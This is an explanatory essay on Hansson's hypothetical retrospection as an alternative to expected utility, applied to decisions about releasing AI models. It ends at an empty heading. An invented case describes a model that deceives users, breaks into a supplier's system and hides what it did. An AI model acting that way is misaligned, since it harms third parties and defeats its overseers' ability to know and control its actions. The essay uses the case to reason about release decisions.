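# Sven Ove Hansson's hypothetical retrospection and its use in decisions about AI

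## Why Hansson looked for an alternative to expected utility

Hypothetical retrospection is a method for making moral decisions when nobody can know the outcome. Before choosing, the decision-maker imagines looking back on the choice from several possible futures, including ones in which it ended badly, and asks each time whether it was right given what they knew at the time of choosing. Other writers have since applied the method to new technology, including AI, and programmers have turned it into an algorithm for machines.

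The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson developed hypothetical retrospection as an alternative to expected utility, the standard way of weighing risks. He set out the method in a journal article, *Hypothetical Retrospection* (2007), and again in the book *The Ethics of Risk* (2013). Hansson became a professor at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm in 2000. According to his CV (2016), he had earlier served as secretary general of the government committee that reformed Sweden's controls on hazardous chemicals.

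### The standard calculation

Decision theory, the study of how to choose well given what one values, divides lack of knowledge in two. *Risk* is lack of knowledge that probabilities can express, and *uncertainty* is lack of knowledge that they cannot. Someone betting on a fair die faces risk. Someone wondering how an entirely new kind of machine might fail mostly faces uncertainty. The line is less clean than it looks. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), an entry revised in 2022, Hansson points out that the only clear cases of known probabilities are textbook dice and coins, so that almost every real decision involves uncertainty. People who treat such a decision as a case of risk are simplifying it, often usefully. (Hansson sometimes lets the word "risk" cover both.)

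Expected utility is the usual tool for risk. Take every possible outcome of an option, multiply its value by its probability, and add up the results. For an option with $n$ possible outcomes:

$$EU = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i u_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $i$ and $u_i$ is its value. The rule is to choose the option with the highest total.

Risk analysts commonly measure bad outcomes in deaths. In an example from Hansson's *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, an operation carries a 1% chance of an accident that kills five people and a 2% chance of another that kills one, so the expected number of deaths is 0.01 × 5 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.07. The paper also quotes a real estimate in which a meltdown that kills 50,000 people, with a probability of 1 in 100 million per reactor per year, accounts for only about 2% of the average harm to health from reactor accidents. Hansson's 2007 article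 gives a starker example of this method, in which a 1 in 1,000 chance that 1,000 people will die counts the same as the certainty that one person will.

### Hansson's complaints

One of Hansson's objections is to how philosophers divide the work. Hansson (2004) writes in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that moral philosophers mostly judge acts whose outcomes they treat as known. Decision theorists then take those judgments as given, add probabilities, and derive what a rational person should do. Under this division, neither group asks whether taking a risk, or exposing someone else to one, is itself wrong.

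The encyclopedia entry illustrates the gap by comparing throwing a brick from a tall building onto a person with throwing it without checking whether anyone is below. The moral difference between these acts is not obviously a difference in probability. A decision theorist can answer by describing outcomes in more detail, so that a death through malice and a death through carelessness are different outcomes with different values. Hansson grants that this accounts for a good deal, including rights and intentions, but argues that it still misses the wrong of taking the risk, which is not a property of any of the outcomes. The thrower was careless even if the brick lands on an empty pavement. A defender of expected utility could include the carelessness in the description of the harmless outcome too, but someone would then have to judge how bad it was before doing the calculation, so the calculation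 would not answer that moral question.

Waiting to judge an act by its actual outcome does not help. Hansson imagines an engineer who decides not to reinforce a bridge before a single very heavy transport crosses it, although the bridge has a 50% chance of collapsing. The bridge holds, so judged by its outcome the decision was right, but few people would accept that. The engineer also needed guidance before the transport set off.

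Another complaint is that risk-benefit analysis, which compares summed risks with summed benefits, does not account for who bears the risk and who gains. Suppose a polluting factory brings economic benefits to the Swedish population that outweigh the total damage to health. The neighbours bear all of that damage and receive only a small share of the money, but the sum is the same as if the damage had been spread evenly.

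Hansson also gives a harsher case. Gas is leaking in a chemical factory, and the only competent repairman would have a 0.9 probability of dying if he went in. The alternative is to vent the gas, which would give each of 10,000 people nearby a 0.001 probability of dying. Sending in the repairman leads to 0.9 expected deaths and venting the gas leads to 10, so minimizing expected deaths means sending him in. Hansson holds that a rational person may refuse to send him, out of fairness to him. That is debatable, since ten expected deaths is a lot to accept for the sake of fairness to one man. It is harder to dispute that his near-certain death matters in a way that adding up expected deaths leaves out.

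Hansson's remaining complaint, and the most distinctive, is that expected utility is unstable, meaning that people stop believing in it once a serious accident has happened. A company that applied it consistently would defend many accidents as acceptable results of a policy that was beneficial on balance. Companies seldom do this, and instead say that they should have done more or that somebody else was responsible. Accident investigation boards are told to find out what happened, why, and how to prevent a repeat, but not whether an expected utility calculation could justify the accident.

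### Does an accident count against the calculation?

This evidence is weaker than it first appears. A company facing lawsuits and bereaved families has strong reasons not to mention averages, whether or not its decision was sound. An investigation board exists to prevent the next accident, so it would ask the same questions whether the risk was well judged or reckless.

People also judge decisions differently once they know the outcome. The psychologists Baron and Hershey (1988) point out that learning the outcome can change how probable we think it was, and can also change our opinion of the decision directly, even when we know what the probabilities were. They call the direct effect outcome bias. If it explains why people change their minds about a decision after an accident, a defender of expected utility can say that their original judgment was sound and the later one is a mistake.

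Hansson partly answers this in a footnote, where he says that an accident is also evidence and gives people a reason to reconsider whether they were justified in thinking it so improbable. So some of the change of mind may be reasonable. But the accident discredits the probability estimate, and the rule of multiplying utilities by probabilities and adding the results could still be right.

The example of the thousand deaths also has a gap, as Hansson concedes in another footnote. Expected utility theory does not require a thousand deaths to be a thousand times as bad as one. That valuation comes from risk analysts, who use it almost universally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a choice that illustrates its effect, between a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies and a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die. If every death counts equally, the expected tolls are 0.001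 and 0.0005 deaths, and expected utility favours the second option. If a disaster with fifty deaths counts as more than a hundred times as bad as a single death, it favours the first. Expected utility can therefore reflect a special dread of large disasters if the dread is included in the value of the outcome, but it cannot give a small probability more than its proportional weight. That requires a different rule, such as the prospect theory of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which replaces each probability with a decision weight.

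The part of the complaint that remains is practical. If decision-makers cannot bring themselves to defend a decision to the people it injured, either they left something out when they decided or they are judging badly now. Expected utility does not help them tell which.

### Where the calculation works, and where it runs out

Hansson does not reject expected utility across the board. Suppose a country expects 300 traffic deaths a year if seat belts are compulsory and 400 if they are optional. If the aim is to reduce the number of deaths and the estimates are accurate, Hansson accepts the calculation as a strong argument for compulsion. (The usual objection, that such a law is paternalistic, is a quarrel with the aim and leaves the arithmetic alone.)

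This works because of the law of large numbers. Across very many road accidents, the random variation largely cancels out, so the actual difference will be close to the expected 100 deaths. If deaths occur independently of one another, each yearly total will typically differ from its average by only 17 to 20. The chance that the safer policy leads to at least as many deaths as the other in a given year is then below 1 in 10,000, so for practical purposes the government knows which policy will result in fewer deaths.

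Hansson also describes a choice between a 0.001 probability of an event that kills fifty people and a 0.1 probability of an event that kills one. The expected numbers of deaths are 0.05 and 0.1, so maximizing expected utility again means choosing the first option. But this is a single choice, so the outcomes don't average out over many cases. Most probably nobody will die either way, and the person choosing doesn't know which option would lead to fewer deaths. Hansson argues that such a case, taken in isolation, offers no compelling reason to maximize expected utility.

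Hansson himself gives a good reply to this. Regulators rarely face one such choice in isolation. If they apply the same rule to every decision about safety equipment in cars, good and bad luck average out across the decisions and the total damage falls. The more decisions they group together, the larger the accidents that can average out in this way.

However, people can only bundle decisions in manageable groups, and the choice of group affects the result. For example, protecting workers against radiation may get a different priority on a list of radiation hazards than on a list of workplace hazards. Some events are also too large for any bundle. A nuclear war or an ecological threat to human life would not average out even if people maximized expected utility in every decision.

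Decision theorists have an argument for expected utility that does not depend on the long run. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if maximizing the expected value of some utility function, even when making a single choice. This is a serious defence of the theory, but it gives little support to risk analysis as practised, because the theorem does not specify the utilities and so gives no reason to value outcomes by adding up deaths. The conditions are also disputed. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais published examples in which violating them seems reasonable to many people.

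### Why not simply avoid regret?

If a decision is going to look different after a disaster, one remedy is to consider that later view before deciding. People often do this when they say "don't do that, you'll regret it". The philosopher John Rawls made it a principle, writing that a rational individual acts "so that he need never blame himself no matter how things finally transpire". Economists formalized the idea in 1982 as regret theory. *Why You'll Regret Not Reading This Paper* (Schroeder, 2018) explains that, in this theory, people place a negative value on regret, which grows with the gap between what they got and what another choice could have given them.

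Hansson treats predicted regret as a first approximation, then shows why it cannot guide decisions. Suppose you decline to put your savings into a high-risk company, and half a year later its shareholders are rich. You may well regret not investing but still recognise that declining was the right decision given what you knew.

Hansson distinguishes two kinds of regret, following the philosopher Weber (1998). Outcome regret is about how things turned out. Decision-making regret requires that you can see, looking back, a reason for choosing differently that was already available to you. The investor has plenty of outcome regret but no grounds for decision-making regret. The psychologists Zeelenberg and Pieters (2007), in *A Theory of Regret Regulation 1.0*, similarly distinguish regret about an outcome from regret about the process of deciding. No decision rule can guarantee that you will avoid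 every sort of regret, because that depends partly on luck.

Hansson also cites several philosophers against regret avoidance. Bernard Williams, in the essay "Moral Luck", which the website Information Philosopher reproduces, objects to Rawls that the later self who will do the judging is "the product of my earlier choices". Williams imagines a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, who abandons people with claims on him in order to pursue his art. If he succeeds, he will look back from a life that gets much of its meaning from that success, and he cannot then regret the decision at the deepest level. If he fails as a painter, he will. On the day he leaves he has no way of knowing which of these people he will be, and they do not judge by the same standard. (Williams adds that if we are answerable to our future selves as a trustee is to a ward, we ought to be very cautious with nearly everything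 we have, whereas Rawls seems to have meant the principle to leave open how much risk to take.)

Hansson credits Lloyd Humberstone and Paul Weirich with showing, by different arguments, that it can be rational to do something you know you will regret. Humberstone's argument, as Zeelenberg and Pieters report it, is about a bet on a football match. If you lose, you regret the wasted money, and if you win, you may regret not having staked more.

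Schroeder illustrates the point with a case from Donald Regan. Ten miners are trapped in one of two shafts, flood water is coming, and you have no idea which shaft they are in. If you block the shaft they are in, all ten live, but if you block the other one, all ten drown. If you block neither, one miner drowns and nine survive. Guessing would save five on average, so you should leave both shafts open. Yet you already know that once you learn where the miners were, you will think you should have blocked that shaft. That later judgment will be better informed than your present one, but it is the wrong guide to what you should do now. Schroeder defends a role for expected regret in major personal decisions, as part of the story people tell about their own lives, but as a guide to what one ought to do it is at best a heuristic.

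A better method would have to make people consider the bad outcomes before they choose, so that their reasons still hold if one of those outcomes occurs. It would have to judge the decision by the information available at the time, to avoid the investor's regret and the second thoughts at the mine. Because of Williams's objection, it would also have to use the values the decision-maker holds when choosing, since nobody can consult the values of their later self. Hansson wanted it to explicitly consider who takes a risk and who imposes it, and to work without an exact probability for every event. It should still allow the seat-belt calculation, because the numbers there are large enough to trust.

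## How hypothetical retrospection works

Hansson starts with everyday moral advice that he calls the foresight argument, which is to think about what your act will lead to. Someone tempted to drink heavily tonight can foresee tomorrow morning fairly well, and that may be enough to stop them. A risky decision is harder because it can lead to any of several courses of events, or *branches*, and the decision-maker has to think through each important branch.

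The decision-maker first lists the *alternatives*, which are the options open to them. For each alternative, they search for the possible future developments, or *branches*, in which it would be hardest to defend. They imagine standing at some moment in such a branch (a *viewpoint*) and judge whether they chose rightly. They then choose the alternative that is most defensible from these viewpoints.

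### Searching for the hardest branch

Nobody can examine every branch, so the search has to be selective. Hansson's rule of thumb is to look for the circumstances in which each alternative would be hardest to defend. This differs from planning for the most likely course of events or imagining only accidents. An expensive safety measure is usually hardest to defend if nothing goes wrong and the money was needed elsewhere. A search limited to accidents would therefore make the most cautious alternative look better than it is.

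Some viewpoints lie beyond the decision-maker's lifetime. For those, Hansson suggests imagining a judge who shares the decision-maker's moral standards.

The alternatives also need to be compared from the same point in time. Suppose you can choose between 10,000 euros a month from now and a lottery ticket that has a 50% chance of paying 30,000 euros a year from now and otherwise pays nothing. If you look back after one month, you know how the first alternative turned out but not the second. Hansson likens this to judging two opera performances from a sound recording of one and a silent film of the other. The viewpoint should be a year ahead, when you have either had the 10,000 euros for eleven months, won 30,000, or won nothing. Choosing the ticket is probably hardest to defend if you won nothing. Whether you could defend it then depends partly on things that the ticket's average payout of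 15,000 euros leaves out, such as whether you needed the money for rent.

### Judging from inside a branch

Hansson's main illustration is a factory owner who installs an expensive fire alarm in a building used only temporarily. When the building goes out of use, the alarm has never rung. The owner can still think he was right to install it, because when he made the decision he had to consider possible futures in which the alarm would have saved lives.

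If a fire then breaks out, the owner may regret not installing sprinklers, which would have worked much better but cost much more. Yet he can still defend his decision, because a future without a fire was much more probable, and in that future the cost of the sprinklers would have prevented other investments.

This kind of defence depends on four conditions that Hansson places on the judging.

The owner has to judge his decision by what he was justified in believing when he made it. He cannot use the judgment "Given what I now know, I should have bought sprinklers", because he does not have that knowledge when he is choosing. An owner who assumed that the wiring was sound without having it checked could not defend himself by saying that he had believed it.

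The decision-maker also has to judge by his present values, even though he imagines judging later, because Hansson holds that only these values bind him now. If he expects to become more callous with age, he has no reason to apply a callous person's standards today. This deals with Bernard Williams's worry about a later self with different values, but only by excluding that self's values. Hansson does allow people to plan for changes in their preferences, such as expecting to tire of city life, and he admits that the line between preferences and moral values is not always clear.

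The judgment covers the whole branch up to the viewpoint, not only the final state. If a fire injures a worker who has fully recovered by the time of the imagined judgment, the injury still counts, and so does how it came about, including who exposed whom to the danger and who saved money by doing so.

Finally, the owner may use arguments from any one branch that refer to the others, and the fire example depends on this. If he could consider only the branch he was in, the alarm would be a waste of money whenever there was no fire, doing without sprinklers would be a mistake whenever there was one, and hardly any decision would pass.

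The judgment is also always a comparison with the available alternatives. The computer scientists Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023) give an example from Hansson's 2013 book in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*. You can have an apple, or toss a coin and win a holiday in Hawaii if it lands heads. If you toss the coin and lose, you can still say that an even chance of the holiday was worth far more than an apple. If you take the apple, you have to admit that you passed up that chance for very little. Kolker and colleagues call the second case *negative retrospection*, meaning that the decision was wrong given what you knew. They avoid the word "regret" because people can also regret a sound decision.

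### The decision rule

Hansson's rule is to choose an alternative that is acceptable from every viewpoint that can follow from choosing it. "Acceptable" means morally permissible, not necessarily best. Several alternatives may meet this standard, some better than others, and Hansson leaves the decision-maker free to choose among them.

Sometimes no option passes the test, which Hansson expects mainly when the stakes are high and interests conflict. After a serious accident, people almost always learn something that changes how they see their earlier conduct, and they can rarely say that they did enough to prevent it. But the precautions that would have let them say so might be so expensive and cumbersome that nobody could defend them in the far more probable branches where no accident happens.

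Hansson treats such a case as a generalized moral dilemma, meaning a choice in which every alternative is unacceptable from at least one viewpoint. This condition is easier to meet than the one for an ordinary moral dilemma, in which every alternative is wrong, so there will be more dilemmas of this kind.

His advice for a dilemma is to come as close as possible to full acceptability. Let $A$ be the set of alternatives and $V$ the set of viewpoints, and let $f(a,v)$ be the degree to which alternative $a$ violates moral requirements as seen from viewpoint $v$. A score of zero means no violation. Find the highest score that each alternative receives from any viewpoint, then choose the alternative for which this highest score is lowest:

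$$\text{choose } a \text{ so that } \max_{v \in V} f(a,v) \le \max_{v \in V} f(a',v) \text{ for every } a' \in A$$

The formula also covers the easier case, since an alternative that is acceptable from every viewpoint has a highest score of zero.

In Hansson's example, the factory owner can defend installing the alarm whatever happens. To show how the rule works in a dilemma, suppose instead that he can't fully defend it in every outcome, and that he judges the outcomes as in this table, which uses invented scores.

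| Alternative | If there is a fire | If there is no fire | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Alarm | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Sprinklers | 0 | 4 | 4 |

No row contains only zeros, so this is a dilemma. The alarm has the lowest worst score, so the owner should install it. He will have something to answer for whichever outcome occurs, but less than he could have had with either of the other options.

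### Why this is not maximin

The rule looks like maximin, an older rule from decision theory under which people choose the alternative whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Maximin ignores probabilities. If the owner used it, he would compare a fire that kills people, a fire that destroys the building after everyone has got out, and a bill for sprinklers. If the bill were less bad than losing the building, he would buy the sprinklers no matter how unlikely a fire was.

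Hansson's scores measure how wrong the decision was given what the owner knew, including what he knew about probabilities. A fire in the building with the alarm may be a very bad outcome but score only 2, because a fire was unlikely and sprinklers would have been very expensive.

Suppose instead that the building stands next to a fireworks store. A fire is now much more likely, and the owner knows it. Relying on an alarm becomes harder to defend if there is a fire, so its score in that column might rise from 2 to 6. Buying sprinklers becomes easier to defend even if there is no fire, so their score in the no-fire column might fall from 4 to 1. Sprinklers are now the best option, with a worst score of 1. The higher probability of a fire changed the result by changing the scores, while the possible outcomes and the formula stayed the same.

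### Did the rule for dilemmas change?

Kolker and colleagues cite the 2013 book and not the 2007 article, and they describe a different rule. On their account, if no alternative is fully acceptable, one should choose the alternative that maximizes acceptability in its most probable branches. They also describe the search as a hunt for developments that are both probable and hard to defend. They don't mention the earlier rule, so their paper doesn't settle whether Hansson revised it or they adapted it. (The algorithm they built uses a more exact version of the rule they describe.)

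In the original fire example, the most probable branch is the one without a fire, where having no protection and having an alarm both score 1. A rule based only on that branch would allow the owner to install nothing. If the cost of the alarm raised its score even slightly above 1, the rule would require him to install nothing, even though having no protection scores 9 in a fire.

The 2007 rule suits the purpose of the method better than giving probable branches more attention. Hansson wanted decisions that people could still defend after an accident, and serious accidents are mostly improbable. There is some reason to favor probable branches, since an owner who prepares for every remote disaster will have no money left for anything else, but the 2007 rule already allows for this when the scores take probabilities into account.

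### Does looking back add anything?

Hansson himself raises an obvious objection, which is that looking back from an imagined future is pointless. The owner still ends up judging the decision he is about to make by the values and knowledge he already has, and he could do that directly.

Hansson replies that imagined hindsight makes moral reflection more serious and concrete, and can therefore change its result. He compares it to considering a decision from the position of other people it affects, which also adds no new facts. His short version of the method for risk managers is "make a decision that you can defend also if an accident happens". He thinks this may often be more useful to them than a cost-benefit analysis, because many severe accidents come from careless acts that look indefensible once the accident has happened.

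This is plausible, but it means the objection is partly right, since hypothetical retrospection would add nothing for someone who already gave every consideration its proper weight. The method is an aid for people who overlook things, and experiments would be needed to show how much it helps them. Hansson had no data from applications of the method when he wrote the article.

Under the four conditions, the owner uses only what he knows now, keeps his present values and may take every branch into account. It is then unclear why his verdict should depend on which branch he imagines being in. Leaving a building unprotected seems equally careless whether or not it later burns, just as the engineer was wrong not to reinforce the bridge even though it held. On that view, each row of the table should show the same score in both columns.

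Hansson's remark that people learn from accidents doesn't solve the puzzle, because a real accident provides new evidence, while imagining one only lets people reconsider the evidence they already have. Perhaps the best explanation is that people judge imperfectly. When the owner isn't thinking about a fire, he rates his lack of protection at 1. When he imagines explaining it to the families of dead workers, he notices reasons he had dismissed and rates it at 9. If he then uses the worst score for each alternative, he acts on his most severe judgment of it.

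That is a sensible precaution if people tend to be too easy on themselves before an accident. But the most severe judgment may also be the one that outcome bias has distorted most, and people may not be able to ignore the outcome even when told to. The owner should be able to name the reason that raised the score from 1 to 9. If he can only say that the fire was terrible, he has judged the outcome instead of the decision.

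### Where do the scores come from?

The method seems to have attracted little published criticism, but the function $f$ is open to an obvious objection. Hansson calls the formula "somewhat overexact" and gives no procedure for working out the function's values, so somebody had to supply the scores that determined every result in the fire example.

Hansson does offer some moral guidance. He argues that everyone has a *prima facie* right not to be put at risk by other people's actions, meaning a right that holds unless strong enough reasons override it. The right must often be overridden, or nobody could drive a car. Hansson argues that one person may expose another to a risk if the risk is part of a shared practice that leaves the other person better off. For example, I accept the danger from your car in exchange for your accepting the danger from mine. An owner who saves money by leaving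 workers in an unprotected building would need to show that the workers also gain from the arrangement. This helps to explain why that alternative deserves a high score if there is a fire, but it doesn't settle whether the score should be 9 or 5.

The rule uses only the order of the scores, so it would still select the alarm if the 9 were 900. Calculating expected utility also requires knowing how much worse one outcome is than another. Even when only the order matters, the owner has to rank very different kinds of wrong. If he can't decide whether wasting money that the factory needed is worse than leaving workers with an alarm and no sprinklers, he can't use the rule to choose.

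A related problem arises under moral uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which moral theory is right. In *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty*, van de Poel (2025) considers a government choosing between no lockdown, a partial one and a full one during the COVID-19 pandemic. The government could apply maximin across moral theories by rating each option under each theory and choosing the option whose worst rating is best. Van de Poel objects that this requires a common scale for different theories' ratings, which may not exist, and that it ignores how confident the government is in each theory. In his example, maximin selects no lockdown because of a libertarian theory to which the government gives only 20% credence.

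Hansson's decision-maker has less trouble with the first problem, because the same person applies the same values from every viewpoint. Someone who cares about several things that are hard to compare will still face a milder form of it. The second problem can still arise, because a single far-fetched viewpoint could decide the choice, as the libertarian theory does, unless the scores already account for how far-fetched it is.

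Much depends on how probabilities affect the scores, and Hansson says whether a probability should count for or against an option but not by how much. If a precaution is useful in only one branch, showing that the branch is likely counts in favour of the precaution, and showing that it is unlikely counts against it. This doesn't require numbers, since people can often tell that one event is more plausible than another without being able to assign a probability to either.

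Hansson adds that uncertainty tends to widen the range of permissible choices. Suppose a doctor can prescribe either of two otherwise similar drugs, one with an estimated 70% chance of curing the patient and the other with an estimated 80% chance. If the estimates are reliable and apply to the patient, she is arguably obliged to prescribe the second drug. If they are unreliable, she has more freedom to choose. This seems right for the doctor, but the same principle would be worrying if applied to a company that had not investigated the dangers of its own product. The requirement that beliefs be justified gives some protection against this, and Hansson describes the effect only as a general tendency.

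The method doesn't specify how much weight to give a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fire. Two owners with the same facts and the same concern for their workers could score the alarm differently and make different choices without breaking any of the method's rules.

The formula on its own excludes very little. If someone scores each alternative by how far its expected utility falls short of the best available, and uses that same score from every viewpoint, the formula always selects the alternative with the highest expected utility. If they instead score each alternative by how bad the outcome is in each branch, the formula becomes maximin. Hansson would reject the second way of scoring because it rates outcomes rather than decisions. The first is harder for him to rule out, because a person may sincerely believe that morality requires maximizing expected utility.

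Hansson could reply that he never meant to supply a complete moral theory. He compares hypothetical retrospection to one half of John Rawls's theory of justice, the "original position", which is a set-up for reasoning about principles, separate from the principles Rawls used it to defend. On this view, people bring their own moral arguments to the method, and the search and the four conditions make them test those arguments where they are weakest. The reply is fair, but it means that the scores cannot justify a decision by themselves. Van de Poel makes a similar complaint about governments that would defend a lockdown by pointing to a calculation. An injured worker who asks why there were no sprinklers needs to hear the owner's reasons for leaving them out, which a worst score of 2 does not provide.

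## Using the method for decisions about new technology and AI

A decision-maker who uses hypothetical retrospection applies their own values, which is a weakness when the decision affects many people who have no say in it. A factory owner who cares little about his workers can imagine a fire and still feel that he did nothing wrong. One way to address this is for many people to think through the possible futures together, and Hansson has helped to develop a form of public discussion for this purpose.

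### Convergence seminars

A *convergence seminar* is a discussion among members of the public about an emerging technology. Jebari's thesis *Crucial Considerations* (2012), which includes an essay written with Hansson, describes the format as "founded on the idea of hypothetical retrospection".

The pilot seminars were about nanobiotechnology, which combines biology with engineering at the scale of molecules. They took place in Visby in Sweden, Sheffield in Britain, Lublin in Poland and Porto in Portugal. At each one, the participants split into three groups to discuss different future scenarios. They then formed three new groups, each with members from all the old ones, and finally everyone met for a summary discussion.

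In Hansson's terms, each scenario is a branch, and the regrouping brings together people who have been thinking about different branches. This resembles his rule that someone judging a decision from one branch may use arguments that refer to the others.

The participants wanted the technology to help with environmental and medical problems and to meet the needs of developing countries. Many raised concerns about equality, and all seemed to accept that the public should have more say. They disagreed more about how to steer the technology, especially about how tightly to regulate companies.

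Hansson suggested in 2007 that imagined hindsight might help people agree. He observed that after a real accident, people mostly agree about what should have been done, though they argue about who should have done it. If imagining an accident had the same effect, they might agree in time to prevent it. The pilot seminars give this idea only modest support. Agreement on using a technology to cure diseases is weak evidence because few people would oppose it, and the participants split over regulation, the question on which a government would most need their advice.

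In a questionnaire, participants said that both the different futures and the other participants' views had influenced their advice. The organisers took this as a sign that the format worked. But people can be wrong about what changed their minds, and they can't know what they would have advised after an ordinary discussion. To find out, organisers would have to run ordinary discussions of the same technology and compare the advice.

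Jebari and Hansson's essay covers five further seminars, on brain-machine interfaces, which let a brain and a machine communicate directly through electrical signals.

### Whether to release a model that did badly in tests

Hansson's 2007 article does not mention AI, but the method can be tried on an invented case. Suppose a company runs alignment tests on a new model to check whether it behaves as its developers intend. The company finds that the model sometimes deceives users and goes beyond its authorized tasks.

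The company must choose between releasing the model next month and holding it back until it passes the tests. It should judge both alternatives from the same date. A date one month after the planned release could favor releasing, because customers may already be enjoying the model before any serious harm has appeared, while a delay would so far have brought only disadvantages. A date a year ahead is fairer, because by then the company might have released a repaired version if it had chosen to delay.

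In one possible future, the company releases the model, and a business gives it network access to tidy up some records. The model goes beyond that task, breaks into a supplier's system and hides what it has done. The supplier, which never chose to use the model, loses months of work. The company can't say that nobody could have known, because its own tests had found deception and a disregard for limits. It could argue, like the factory owner who did without sprinklers, that the harm was improbable and the precaution too expensive. But here the precaution was a delay of some months, and the harm was of the kind the tests had found. The argument would be stronger if those tests had a record of false alarms.

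Now suppose that nothing goes wrong. The company still released a model that it knew to be deceptive, and like the engineer whose bridge held, it may have been lucky. A quiet year therefore doesn't prove that the critics of the release were too nervous, though the company will be tempted to think so. To justify the release, it needs a reason that it already had when it decided, such as monitoring that would probably have stopped the model before it did much damage.

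A decision to delay must be examined in the same way. If the company holds its model back, its customers might go to a rival whose model then causes a long power cut. In that case, the company should have released its own model only if it was justified in believing that the rival's model was more dangerous, that a release would have kept customers away from it, and that its own model would have done less damage. Companies have a financial interest in believing all this, so the evidence needs to be good. The company should also have warned the rival if its tests had found a fault that the rival's model was likely to share, a duty that is easy to miss when the only question is whether to release.

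Delay may be hardest to defend in a branch where the harm comes from not having the model, rather than from an AI accident. In one such branch, a hospital had planned to use the model to check prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations. The model comes out six months late, and in the meantime several patients die from combinations it would have caught. Telling their families that the model had failed some tests would not be enough. The company would have to explain why it could not have given the hospital limited access, with the model cut off from other systems and a pharmacist checking its advice. It would also have to show that it had spent the six months repairing the faults rather than simply shelving the model.

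In this invented case, general release is the hardest option to defend, but a complete delay isn't easy to defend either. The best alternative, which was not among the original options, is probably to hold back the general release, work on the faults, and allow a few closely supervised uses in which the faults matter little. Someone with good evidence that the rival was much more dangerous might reasonably disagree. Nobody has reliable probabilities for most of these branches, so an expected utility calculation would rest largely on guesses. By looking back from these branches, the company can at least learn what to investigate before it decides, beginning with how well its tests predict what a model does in use.

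### If nobody is left to look back

Some AI researchers fear that future systems could kill everyone, leaving nobody to judge the decision. Hansson suggests an imagined judge for viewpoints beyond the decision-maker's lifetime. This judge can also assess a decision that leads to extinction, since Hansson's proposal does not require anybody else to be alive.

Such a viewpoint may do little to help the person deciding. Hansson recommends looking back because he thinks it makes moral reflection more serious and concrete. He wants people to imagine fully realistic situations, and he presents the imagined judge as an exception. A factory owner may take the risk of a fire more seriously when he imagines facing the families of dead workers, but imagining a judge looking over an empty planet is unlikely to have the same effect.

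A developer can avoid this problem by choosing an earlier viewpoint, since Hansson allows any moment in a branch. The developer could choose the last week in which people understand what is happening and can still ask who took this risk with their lives, and why. The developer can also see at that point what is about to be lost. Whether the loss includes the lives of later generations depends on the developer's present values, as everything else in the method does.

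Extinction is a further problem for the decision rule, which selects the alternative with the lowest worst score. Hardly any explanation would satisfy people in the last week before extinction, so an alternative that might lead to it is likely to have a very high worst score. But someone with enough imagination can trace a path to extinction from almost any alternative. Releasing a model might help a terrorist make a virus, and withholding it might deprive scientists of the tool that would have stopped one.

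In *Coping with the Unpredictable Effects of Future Technologies*, Hansson (2011) calls an argument a *mere possibility argument* if it draws a conclusion from the bare possibility that an action will have some effect. He thinks people deciding about new technology cannot avoid such arguments. He argues that technology assessment and risk analysis have failed to predict the effects of technological choices, so decisions should instead be based on systematic studies of alternative futures.

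Hansson proposes five steps for handling such arguments. First, people search for mere possibilities that point in different directions, as the two about the virus do. Second, they evaluate these possibilities scientifically, which may refute some and make others more specific. Third, they apply two symmetry tests, which roughly means looking for equally good arguments on the other side. Fourth, they judge how serious the remaining arguments are by asking whether the technology is novel, whether its effects could be unlimited in space and time, and whether it interferes with complex systems. The last step is hypothetical retrospection, which aims to find a course of action that people will be able to defend afterwards.

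Discarding the weakest possibilities before looking back makes it less likely that a single far-fetched viewpoint will decide everything. Advanced AI raises concern on all three criteria of seriousness because it is new, copies of it can spread anywhere, and companies are connecting it to financial markets and computer networks that nobody fully understands. So an argument that AI might cause a catastrophe would probably survive the fourth step if it had survived the earlier ones. The argument about the scientists might survive too, and then the developer would have to look back from both futures.

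No procedure can evaluate a possibility that nobody has thought of. In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, Hansson (2004) uses the term *great uncertainty* for situations in which people lack more than probabilities. They may not know what their options are, what could result from them, which experts to trust, or even how to value the outcomes. Much of this applies to a company developing a new kind of AI, which could easily miss the branch that would be hardest to defend because nobody has thought of it.

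Jebari (2014), in *Human Enhancement and Technological Uncertainty*, takes up an extreme form of this problem, the threats to humanity's survival that nobody has yet identified. Jebari's proposal is to build refuges that could withstand many kinds of catastrophe. It is separate from the work on convergence seminars, but it fits Hansson's way of thinking well. Like the fire alarm that never rang, a refuge could be a defensible purchase even if nobody ever needed it, provided that it didn't cost too much. And the builders would not have to know which catastrophe they were preparing for. (A refuge might be of little use against a hostile AI that could find it.)

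### How far ahead to look

Hansson does not expect people to search very far into the future for the branch in which a choice is hardest to defend. The further ahead they look, the less certain they can be about what difference their choice will make, so the differences in value between branches will generally be smaller.

That seems right for the fire alarm, which will hardly matter to anyone in two hundred years. Assuming the same about extinction would be a serious mistake, because the difference between a world with people and a world without them does not fade with time. The effects of a dictatorship that used AI to make itself impossible to overthrow may not fade either.

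Hansson's argument allows for such cases. He says only that the search will stay out of the far future "in typical cases", because differences between branches usually shrink. Where they don't shrink, that reason no longer applies and the search should continue. The danger is that a busy company will treat his observation as a fixed limit and never look more than, say, five years ahead.

How far ahead a company needs to look when releasing an AI model depends on how long it could still undo the decision. If customers use the model on the company's own computers, the company can switch it off when something goes wrong. But if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that anyone needs to run a copy, it can never be sure of getting them all back. Publishing the weights therefore needs viewpoints much further ahead, including ones in which people have found dangerous uses for the model that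 nobody knew about when it came out.

Delay is often easier to undo than release, since the company can release the model later. But a later release can't help the hospital patients who died during the six months, and a company that considered only humanity's distant future would overlook them.

### Uncertainty as an excuse

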